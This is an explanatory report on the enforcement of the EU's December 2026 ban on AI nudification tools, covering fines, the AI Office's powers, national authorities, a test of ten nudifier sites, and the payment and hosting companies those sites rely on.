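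British law is the strictest of the three on the person who makes the image. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. In many EU countries, making such an image without sharing it might not be a crime. The British definition of an intimate image also includes images of people in underwear, which the EU's ban does not cover.

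The British government used the Crime and Policing Bill to target the tools as well. One offence covers AI systems made to generate CSAM and carries up to five years in prison. The government also promised to criminalise creating or supplying nudification tools, first in December 2025 and again after the Grok episode. An individual developer can go to prison for these offences, whereas the EU's ban relies mainly on fines against companies. British laws often leave the start date of new offences to later regulations, so an offence may not apply as soon as Parliament passes it.

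The UK's 48-hour rule also followed the Grok episode. The government announced it in February 2026 and proposed fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. By October, Shultz and colleagues were describing both the American and British rules as newly enacted.

### Would a 48-hour deadline help in the EU?

A fixed deadline would probably help, because the person depicted would know exactly when a platform had broken the law, and a regulator could count missed deadlines without arguing about what "timely" means. Sexual fakes of real people are also easier to judge than most disputed posts, because the person depicted can confirm that they didn't consent.

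But other sites can copy an image within 48 hours, and the 48 hours begin only after somebody finds and reports it. An anonymous site abroad that ignores the DSA would also ignore a deadline.

Short deadlines also encourage platforms to delete images before checking whether the request is valid. Somebody could use a false request to remove lawful nudity, satire or journalism, and the Take It Down Act gives the person who posted it no appeal procedure. The DSA already requires platforms to explain most removals and requires larger ones to offer an appeal. The EU could add a removal deadline for intimate images and keep those protections.

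## Who enforces the ban, and how large can fines be?

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the ban against chatbots that run on their maker's own model and against AI tools built into very large platforms. National authorities enforce it against nearly everyone else, including most dedicated nudifiers. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a nudifier business with a turnover of €3 million risks a fine of at most €210,000. When the ban began to apply, three member states had not yet named an authority to enforce it.

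### How Article 75 divides the work

The Omnibus rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or group developed both the model and the system
- systems that are very large online platforms or search engines under the DSA, or are part of one

National market surveillance authorities supervise the rest, except for AI that the EU's own institutions supply or use, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the Supervisor as one of three enforcers.

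National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company built both the model and the system. These include AI related to products with their own EU safety laws, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Few of them generate pictures of people. A phone's photo editor is a less obvious case, because the EU's law on radio equipment covers phones and is on the AI Act's list of product laws. If the editor counts as "related to" the phone, a national authority would supervise it.

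The AI Office supervises Grok on X both because xAI developed the model and the chatbot and because X is a very large platform. The Office also supervises Grok's separate app and website, because they run on xAI's own model. If X had used another company's model, the Office would still supervise the chatbot inside X, but a national authority would supervise a separate app.

National authorities enforce the ban against a small nudifier site that runs on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, unless the operator belongs to Alibaba's group. They also enforce it if the operator trained a model that can only undress people, because such a model isn't general-purpose.

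Because of this division, the Commission's AI Office can't open an AI Act case against ordinary nudifier sites, the best-known targets of the ban, although it can act without a complaint in cases it does handle. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to enforce the ban actively from the first day instead of waiting for complaints, according to a press release from the Austrian Greens, Grüne (2026).

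The AI Office mostly supervises providers. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer also provides the system or belongs to the provider's group. If an advertising agency uses Grok to make a sexual fake of an actress, a national authority handles the agency's breach, while the Office deals with any failure in Grok's safeguards.

### What the AI Office can do to a company

The new Articles 75a to 75d set out the Office's powers. It can use many of them before it opens a formal investigation.

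The Office will usually start by asking for information. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It does have to answer a request made by formal decision. For an image generator, the obvious things to ask for are test results, complaints and a list of known ways around the filters. Fines for a large company can reach €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover for a misleading answer, and €15 million or 3% for ignoring a formal decision, whichever is higher in each case.

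The Office can also carry out inspections, remotely or on site. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is necessary. The power of entry covers only property in the EU, so it is of limited use against a company whose engineers and servers are in California.

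For such a company, access to the system itself is more useful. The Office can order a provider to grant this access, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. It can also appoint outside experts, who could measure how often the safeguards fail without relying on the company's own tests. An order to keep data matters because a company can change its filters quickly, and old logs may be the only good evidence of how the system behaved before.

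A company can try to end an investigation by offering commitments. For example, it might promise to stop its system from editing photos of real people until its filters pass an independent test. If the Office accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information, or if the facts change materially. Commitments could protect people much sooner than a long legal dispute, but the company would normally escape a fine for images its system had already made.

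Without a deal, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it can establish a breach. These explain what it thinks the company should change. The company can defend itself and see the evidence, apart from confidential and internal documents. In its final decision, the Office can order the company to fix the system within a reasonable period. It can also restrict the system or withdraw it from the market, after notifying the national authorities concerned. It must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty. None of these articles sets a deadline for finishing a case.

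The Office can add a fine for the breach and impose periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until the company does what the Office has ordered, such as letting inspectors in or repairing a filter. The limit per day is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. Read literally, the second half of the phrase could let the Office take a year's turnover in 20 days, which can't be the intention because the payments must be proportionate.

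On that reading, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, or about €27.4 million a day, could have to pay up to €1.37 million for each day of delay. A full year of delay would cost it up to €500 million, or 5% of its annual turnover.

Companies can challenge fines and periodic payments at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them. The Office has five years to impose a penalty. If a breach is continuing, the five years start when it ends.

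It is uncertain whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The number working on nudifiers could be much smaller, and the unit also has to examine the most advanced AI models. The Omnibus requires that the Office get adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee the Office any money.

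### If there is already a DSA case

The Commission enforces the DSA against very large platforms, so it can end up with two cases about the same chatbot, one on how the platform handles risks and one on the provider's safeguards.

Recital 32 of the amending regulation makes the DSA the "first point of entry" for AI built into such platforms. The Commission should start with the platform's risk assessment, its measures against those risks and its independent audit. The DSA team can ask the AI Office whether a prohibition applies, and the Office can still open its own case.

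This order makes sense if the platform has written a useful risk assessment. It would have achieved little with X, which did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. The AI Office should therefore test a chatbot that undresses people without waiting for a good DSA report.

Under the same recital, the Commission may use information from one case in the other only if the company agrees. If X has already handed over internal documents about Grok in the DSA case, the AI Office may have to request them again under its own powers. This is slow, even though both teams work for the Commission, but it stops the Commission from using a request under one law to collect evidence for another.

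The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A platform with a turnover of €10 billion could in theory be fined €600 million under the DSA and €700 million under the AI Act. The authorities must take account of any final fine for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate, and respect the rule against punishing someone twice.

The two kinds of fine do not overlap for the Grok images of January 2026, because the ban did not yet apply. A new failure in 2027 could lead to both. X might then argue that a missing risk assessment and a missing filter are the same offence. That argument would be stronger if the Commission relied on the missing filter in both cases.

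### How to calculate the maximum fine

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for both providers and deployers that breach the ban. For a large company, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Company | Worldwide turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
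| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small nudifier business | €3 million | €210,000 | €210,000 |
| Medium-sized photo app | €50 million | €3.5 million | €3.5 million |
| Mid-cap software company | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €500 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| Very large company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The first two companies benefit from the lower-of-the-two rule for small and medium-sized enterprises. The mid-cap company does not, as Jarovsky points out.

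If the photo app in the table grows to €60 million in turnover and no longer counts as medium-sized, its maximum fine rises from €3.5 million to €35 million, which is more than half that turnover.

The limit for small companies is hard to justify when a company's whole business is illegal. A nudifier with a turnover of €3 million takes in an average of €250,000 a month, so the maximum fine is less than one month's revenue. An order to stop supplying the tool would hurt it far more. The limit makes more sense for a small company with a lawful photo app and a weak filter, but lawmakers did not distinguish between the two kinds of company.

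Self-employed people can also count as small enterprises. A freelance photographer who earns €60,000 a year and deliberately makes a sexual fake of a client could be fined up to €4,200.

A large group probably can't reduce its fine by putting a nudifier in a small subsidiary. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise takes linked companies into account. In 2025 the Court of Justice also ruled that the maximum GDPR fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, which can include a parent company. The court may well read the AI Act the same way.

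The maximum fine in cases before the AI Office is uncertain. Article 75c first refers to all the limits in Article 99, including the €35 million and 7% for prohibited practices. It then applies the lower limit of €15 million or 3% to infringements of "any applicable provision", which a company could argue includes the ban. The better reading is that the lower limit applies only to duties without a limit of their own, because otherwise a technology giant under the AI Office would face a lower maximum fine than a similar company under a national authority for the same breach.

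Fines can be much lower than these limits. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it harmed, whether it was intentional and how the company responded. A provider that fixed a faulty filter within hours should pay a far smaller fine than one that advertised the fault.

### Which countries have an authority

Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no enforcement authority when the ban began to apply, and 11 other countries had named one only provisionally, according to a Politico count reported in *Stretta Ue ai siti che denudano, ma il divieto nasce zoppo* (Cavalli, 2026). That left 13 of the 27 member states with a final appointment, 16 months after the deadline of 2 August 2025.

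The Austrian Greens, who are in opposition, say the previous government had already done the preparatory work for an authority. In a press release of 1 December, they accuse the current government of announcing a working group instead of passing the necessary law (Grüne, 2026). They have an obvious interest in blaming the government, but nobody disputes that the authority is missing.

Belgium had made the ban a condition of its support for the Omnibus, but its own enforcement law is delayed. It plans to give the central role to its telecoms regulator, BIPT, and has set money aside for the work. The digital minister, Vanessa Matz, told The Brussels Times that the law took longer because Belgium had to appoint several authorities for different sectors. Belgium's parliament had not yet set a date to vote on it.

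The AI Office of Ireland, which is separate from the Commission's AI Office, was only five months old when the ban began to apply. In *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), NewsIreland.EU expects the Irish office to be at the forefront of enforcement because Google, Meta and other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Ireland does lead data protection enforcement for that reason, but Article 75 gives much of the work on AI to the Commission's office. The Commission's office supervises Google's chatbot, which runs on Google's own model, and any AI tool inside Facebook or Instagram. The Irish office may help with inspections in Dublin, and it remains responsible for other companies' systems on the Irish market.

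Italy assigned enforcement to its national cybersecurity agency, ACN, by a decree in October. Cavalli criticises the prime minister's power to appoint and dismiss the agency's director. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities should be independent and impartial. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, has been a target of sexual deepfakes herself, so she has little reason to protect nudifiers. Her influence over the agency would be more worrying in a case about the government's own use of AI.

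The ban still applies in a country without an authority, but nobody there can inspect an ordinary nudifier business or fine it under the AI Act. Each country also needs a single point of contact, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes as the link to the AI Office and authorities in other member states. National authorities must go through this contact point to formally request an AI Office investigation.

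Legal action by the Commission against countries that are late in naming an authority can take years. Even a country that has named one may not have given it the staff or technical equipment to test image generators.

### Reaching an anonymous operator abroad

A national authority can act against a foreign nudifier that targets its market, even if it doesn't know who runs the site. It can use the AI Act together with the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which lets authorities buy and test products under a cover identity. An official could open an account as an ordinary customer, record the site's advertising and check whether the tool asks for consent.

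Finding the operator is harder. The AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but not providers of prohibited ones. The best leads are often the companies the site depends on. In a test of ten large nudifiers, all ten used Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and eight let users log in with a Google account, according to the Austrian Greens' summary in Grüne (2026). At least five accepted payments through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. A payment company usually has to know who receives the money, although the recipient may be a shell company.

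These companies don't break the ban merely by serving a nudifier, because they neither provide nor deploy it. But under the 2019 regulation, online services must cooperate with authorities to reduce the risks of products sold through them. The DSA also sets out a procedure for national orders requiring online services to hand over information about a customer.

If the operator ignores an order to stop, the authority can prohibit the tool on its national market. When the risk is serious and nothing else works, it can demand changes to the website and, if the operator refuses, have internet companies restrict access to it. The 2019 regulation was written mainly for dangerous products such as toys and machines, so an operator might dispute that fake nudes are a "serious risk". The authority would have a good answer, because lawmakers in the Omnibus described nudifiers as a "severe risk" to health,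 safety and fundamental rights.

One country's decision can also take effect elsewhere. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, and if none of them objects within 30 days, the measure counts as justified. The other countries must then restrict the tool on their own markets, so each of them also needs a working authority. The objection period is usually three months, but the AI Act shortens it for prohibited practices.

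Italy's data protection authority had already used data protection law against a nudifier in October 2025, when it temporarily banned the service Clothoff from processing Italian users' data (MLex, *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data*, 2025). The authority used an urgent procedure and opened a broader inquiry into nudification apps. Its order covered only data from Italy, while a measure under the AI Act can target the tool itself and extend to other countries.

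The operator of a blocked website can move it to a new address, and users can get around the block with a VPN. Collecting a fine is even harder than blocking a website. If the operator is anonymous and has no property in the EU, the authority's best chance may be to freeze money still held by a European payment company, if national law allows it.

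## What happened when the ban began to apply?

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still open to users in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December 2026. The European Commission sent questions to Apple, Google and Meta that day, but it announced no case against the websites. The sites rely on ordinary companies for visitors, logins, payments and protection from attacks, so some politicians and researchers want the law to make those companies responsible too. In earlier crackdowns, pressure on such companies made nudifiers harder to find, but some operators carried on in disguise.

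### The test of ten websites

Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz ran the test for Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Shultz is a fellow at Agora Digitale Transformation and also worked on the audit of members of the European Parliament. He and Mantzarlis chose the ten sites by traffic. In October the sites had more than 38 million visits, of which about 6.3 million, or roughly one in six, came from the EU. These figures predate the ban, so they can't show whether it had any effect.

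The sites advertise that they can remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos. Many can also turn a photo into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses.

The testers uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected it because of its content. Eight sites began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The figure of six is the one the testers published, while Grüne put it at five.

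According to NewsIreland.EU, Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research, but the Greens' press release credits only Indicator and Agora. Who commissioned the research matters little for the main finding, because anyone in Germany or Italy with the list can check whether a site opens.

### What the test proves

The woman in the picture does not exist, so the ban did not cover nudes of her, and an operator could claim that his site would have refused a picture of a real person. That claim is hard to believe because, according to Grüne, nine of the ten sites mention consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. "Check one box and you're free to commit all the crimes you would like," Shultz said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting.

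The sites' advertising is better evidence of a breach than the test images, because it describes undressing people as their main service.

An authority would still have to show that each site targets users in the EU. Being able to open a site in Rome doesn't prove this, but millions of visits from the EU are a good reason to investigate. The test also didn't show what two of the sites would have produced, because they would not start undressing the picture without payment.

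### What happened to the tenth site

NewsIreland.EU reported that the tenth site, which was governed by Estonian law, "appeared to have been taken down". It is not clear who took it down or why. The testers published results for all ten sites, so they had probably tested this one before it went offline.

According to Bot Mutiny, two of the ten sites are registered in the EU or connected to it, and the other eight operate from outside. The Estonian site is presumably one of the two. Its operator would have had more reason than most to fear a fine, so its closure could be a small success for the ban. But the site may instead have had a technical fault or moved to a new address, and one closure is too few to show a pattern.

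### The Commission's questions to Apple, Google and Meta

The European Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. It also asked how they had made sure their measures worked.

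The Commission uses requests like this to gather evidence. They can lead to a formal case, but don't mean that it has found a breach. NewsIreland.EU reported on the requests the next day without mentioning a reply from any of the companies.

The choice of companies leaves some gaps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) traced 161 million visits to the ten largest nudifier sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

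| How visitors reached the sites | Share of visits |
| --- | --- |
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Google Search is therefore a sensible target. But the Commission's announcement names Meta and not YouTube or X, the two social media platforms that sent the most visits. YouTube sent 1.82 million and X sent 1.3 million, while Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000.

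Removing the nudifiers from search results would not be enough either. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, examined ten nudifiers and found that Google's first results included pages that list and promote such sites. Users could still reach nudifiers through these lists, so Google would have to deal with the lists as well, and some may look like ordinary product reviews.

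### Is nobody enforcing the ban?

Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of sexual deepfakes, said, "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras." Her Dutch colleague Kim van Sparrentak called on authorities to take every nudifier offline and find the people behind it. A week earlier, they and other members had asked the Commission to investigate Meta and to fund help for victims, according to Grüne.

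No authority could have completed a case on the first day, since it has to gather evidence and hear the operator first. But authorities could have prepared cases in advance, because the sites were well known and the authorities had the same four months' notice as the companies. Three countries, including Schilling's own, had no authority that could have done this.

The Greens direct much of their criticism at the Commission, which they say promised to enforce the ban from day one. The Commission did act that day, but under a different law and against different companies. Most of the ten sites are probably the responsibility of national authorities. The Commission's new complaint tool is similarly limited to complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises. Someone who wants to report an ordinary nudifier has to find the right national office, if there is one.

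### How the sites depend on other companies

All ten sites use Cloudflare. In an earlier study, *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) examined 85 sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare. He estimated that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year.

Websites that publish sexual deepfakes rely on similar companies. Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, reported on a study that found 88 active sites through keyword searches and alerts, and identified Cloudflare, Google and Proton among their dominant suppliers. Google responded that it could not investigate without the specific domains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). That excuse is weaker for the December test, because Mantzarlis's paying subscribers can see the sites' names, which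 he keeps out of his article to avoid publicizing them.

Eight of the ten sites let users log in with a Google account, which is convenient and makes a dubious website look more respectable. Google could withdraw the login without having to assess any images, although users could then register with an email address.

Advertising brings in a small share of visitors, but it can reach people who were not looking for a nudifier. ISD found more than 600 identical adverts that Meta had shown to British users between April and July 2025, despite Meta's commitment not to promote these tools. In December 2026, Mantzarlis again found Meta adverts for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

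The sites also need an image model. At least two of the ten send photos to a model they label as Qwen, but an operator who loses access to one model can quickly find another. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Seven of them would undress a woman in response to a plain request.

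### How the money reaches the operators

At least five of the ten sites accept familiar payment services, according to the Greens, but payment pages can be misleading. ISD surveyed 181 nudifier sites and found signs of Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but it did not check whether the payments worked. It also followed the payment process on 28 sites and found that some card payments passed through cryptocurrency companies. In those cases, the customer sees what looks like a normal card checkout, but the operator receives cryptocurrency and the bank may never learn what the customer bought.

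Some sites accept Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram that people can buy through Apple and Google. Both companies prohibit nudifier apps, but they can still process the payment for the Stars that someone spends on one.

One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited "dealers" to take payments through personal accounts on services such as Revolut and Cash App. It advertised for dealers with a public Google form and promised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Collecting money this way is presumably slower and more expensive than taking cards, and it gives investigators more people to question, but it can keep a nudifier open after it loses its card processor.

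### Should these companies have a duty to act?

The ban does not cover companies that only provide services to nudifiers, so Shultz and colleagues want to give app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars a duty of due diligence. They would have to check for nudifiers among their customers instead of waiting for a victim to complain. The researchers suggest using the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, together with "failure to prevent" liability modelled on British law.

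Under that model, a company can be guilty because someone working on its behalf committed a crime such as bribery, unless the company can prove it had proper procedures to prevent it. Applying the model to payment companies that serve nudifiers would extend it considerably, because a nudifier is a customer of the payment company and does not act for it. EU lawmakers would have to define which customers a company must check, and how thoroughly.

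The researchers found that Google was slow to remove results for domains that authorities had seized. They also propose that search engines remove all results for a domain automatically once it has been seized. This is the easiest of their proposals to defend, since an authority has already made the decision and the search engine only has to follow it.

The other proposals face stronger objections:

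- **Companies may not know what they are supporting.** A payment firm sees a merchant's name and an amount, not the image. ISD found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew what the nudifiers were using their services for.
- **They may drop lawful customers.** If a company risks a penalty for serving a nudifier but none for turning away an adult performer or a legal adult-content generator, refusing all of them is the safest choice.
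- **They would have to make legal judgements.** A site that advertises undressing women is an easy case, but a photo editor with a weak filter is not. Even the authorities have only draft guidelines on that question.
- **Developers of open models could become liable for what strangers do.** AlgorithmWatch has warned against this.

The first objection is less convincing than it sounds, because payment companies already have to know who their business customers are, and an employee could open a nudifier's website and see what it sells. Disguised payments are a real problem, but a duty to take reasonable precautions would not require a company to detect every one.

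The case for new duties is strongest for app stores, advertising platforms and payment companies, because they already review their customers and can refuse one without affecting anyone else. It is weaker for hosts and registrars, which can remove an entire website by mistake. Requiring them to act quickly on an authority's decision would probably achieve much of the benefit with less risk.

The largest platforms already have a similar duty under the DSA. AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes* explains that the law also gives researchers access to the platforms' public data so that they can check compliance. Apple and Google gave AlgorithmWatch data for its research on nudifiers, but X refused, arguing that the request did not concern a systemic risk under the DSA. New duties would have little effect if companies could stop outsiders from checking compliance.

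### Do nudifiers close, move or come back?

App stores have removed many nudifiers, but some operators have found ways to get back in. In November 2025, Offlimits found no apps specifically for making nudes in the Apple and Google stores, and concluded that the stores had apparently succeeded in banning them. In March 2026, ISD easily found such apps in both stores. By June, the same search terms no longer turned them up, which suggests that Apple and Google had acted.

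Searching for obvious words doesn't find apps that hide their purpose. WIRED uncovered a network of more than 400 apps and domains that posed as ordinary tools, such as pet photo or workout apps, and loaded sexual deepfake generators only under certain conditions. Apple removed 19 of the apps, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025, so losing access to one large platform had not put the operator out of business. In a separate test, researchers using accounts for 13-year-olds downloaded 135 nudify apps from the two stores.

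Lawsuits have not solved the problem either. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that Meta sued one provider for advertising nudifiers on its platforms and blocked searches for words such as "nudify", but the problem remained widespread. A case against one advertiser can recover money or stop the company, but doesn't affect that company's competitors.

Closing a single website may also achieve little because an operator with several sites can send customers to another one. ISD found that a smaller number of connected operators often run many of the sites, using shared hosting and branding. Authorities would do better to trace the whole group before they act, although this takes longer and leaves the first site online in the meantime.

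Authorities can also seize a domain, which takes the web address away from the operator. In September 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan seized 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 real people, according to *Deepfake-Pornos* (Wannenmacher, 2026). Prosecutors had not yet charged anyone. The seizure made a large collection of images harder to reach, which is valuable even if the operators return. But these sites published finished deepfakes, so the case is weak evidence about whether customers would follow a nudifier to a new address.

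A site can survive losing a protection service, though the loss can be a serious setback. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, lost Cloudflare's services in 2022 and then those of a Russian competitor. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes how the forum moved between suppliers while its owner built replacements for Cloudflare's main functions. A nudifier could do the same and has revenue to pay for it. But its customers may be less willing than a forum's loyal users to wait weeks for the site to return, because they can switch to another in seconds.

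If an operator can't be found, internet providers can block access to the site. Digital Watch reports that the British government plans guidance requiring providers to block websites that host intimate images and refuse to comply. Research on piracy suggests that blocking can work, but mistakes can affect many other people. TorrentFreak's *Homebrew transparency portal reveals needlessly blocked pirate sites* (2024) describes how Italian providers had to block innocent websites because they shared Cloudflare addresses with the intended targets. All ten nudifiers in the December test use Cloudflare, so an authority should block a site's domain name rather than its IP address.

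The best evidence that restrictions can reduce use comes from Grok. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and the end of March 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them around the turn of the year. After X restricted the function, there were about 33,000 such posts in February and 15,000 in March. Many people evidently stopped asking once Grok no longer complied. Some may have moved to dedicated nudifiers or to Grok's separate app, but the count doesn't show how many.

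The ten largest sites in ISD's study had about 54 million visits a month last winter, compared with 38 million for the ten sites in October. Traffic may really have fallen, but the two lists may be quite different, because ISD also included face-swapping and general editing tools.
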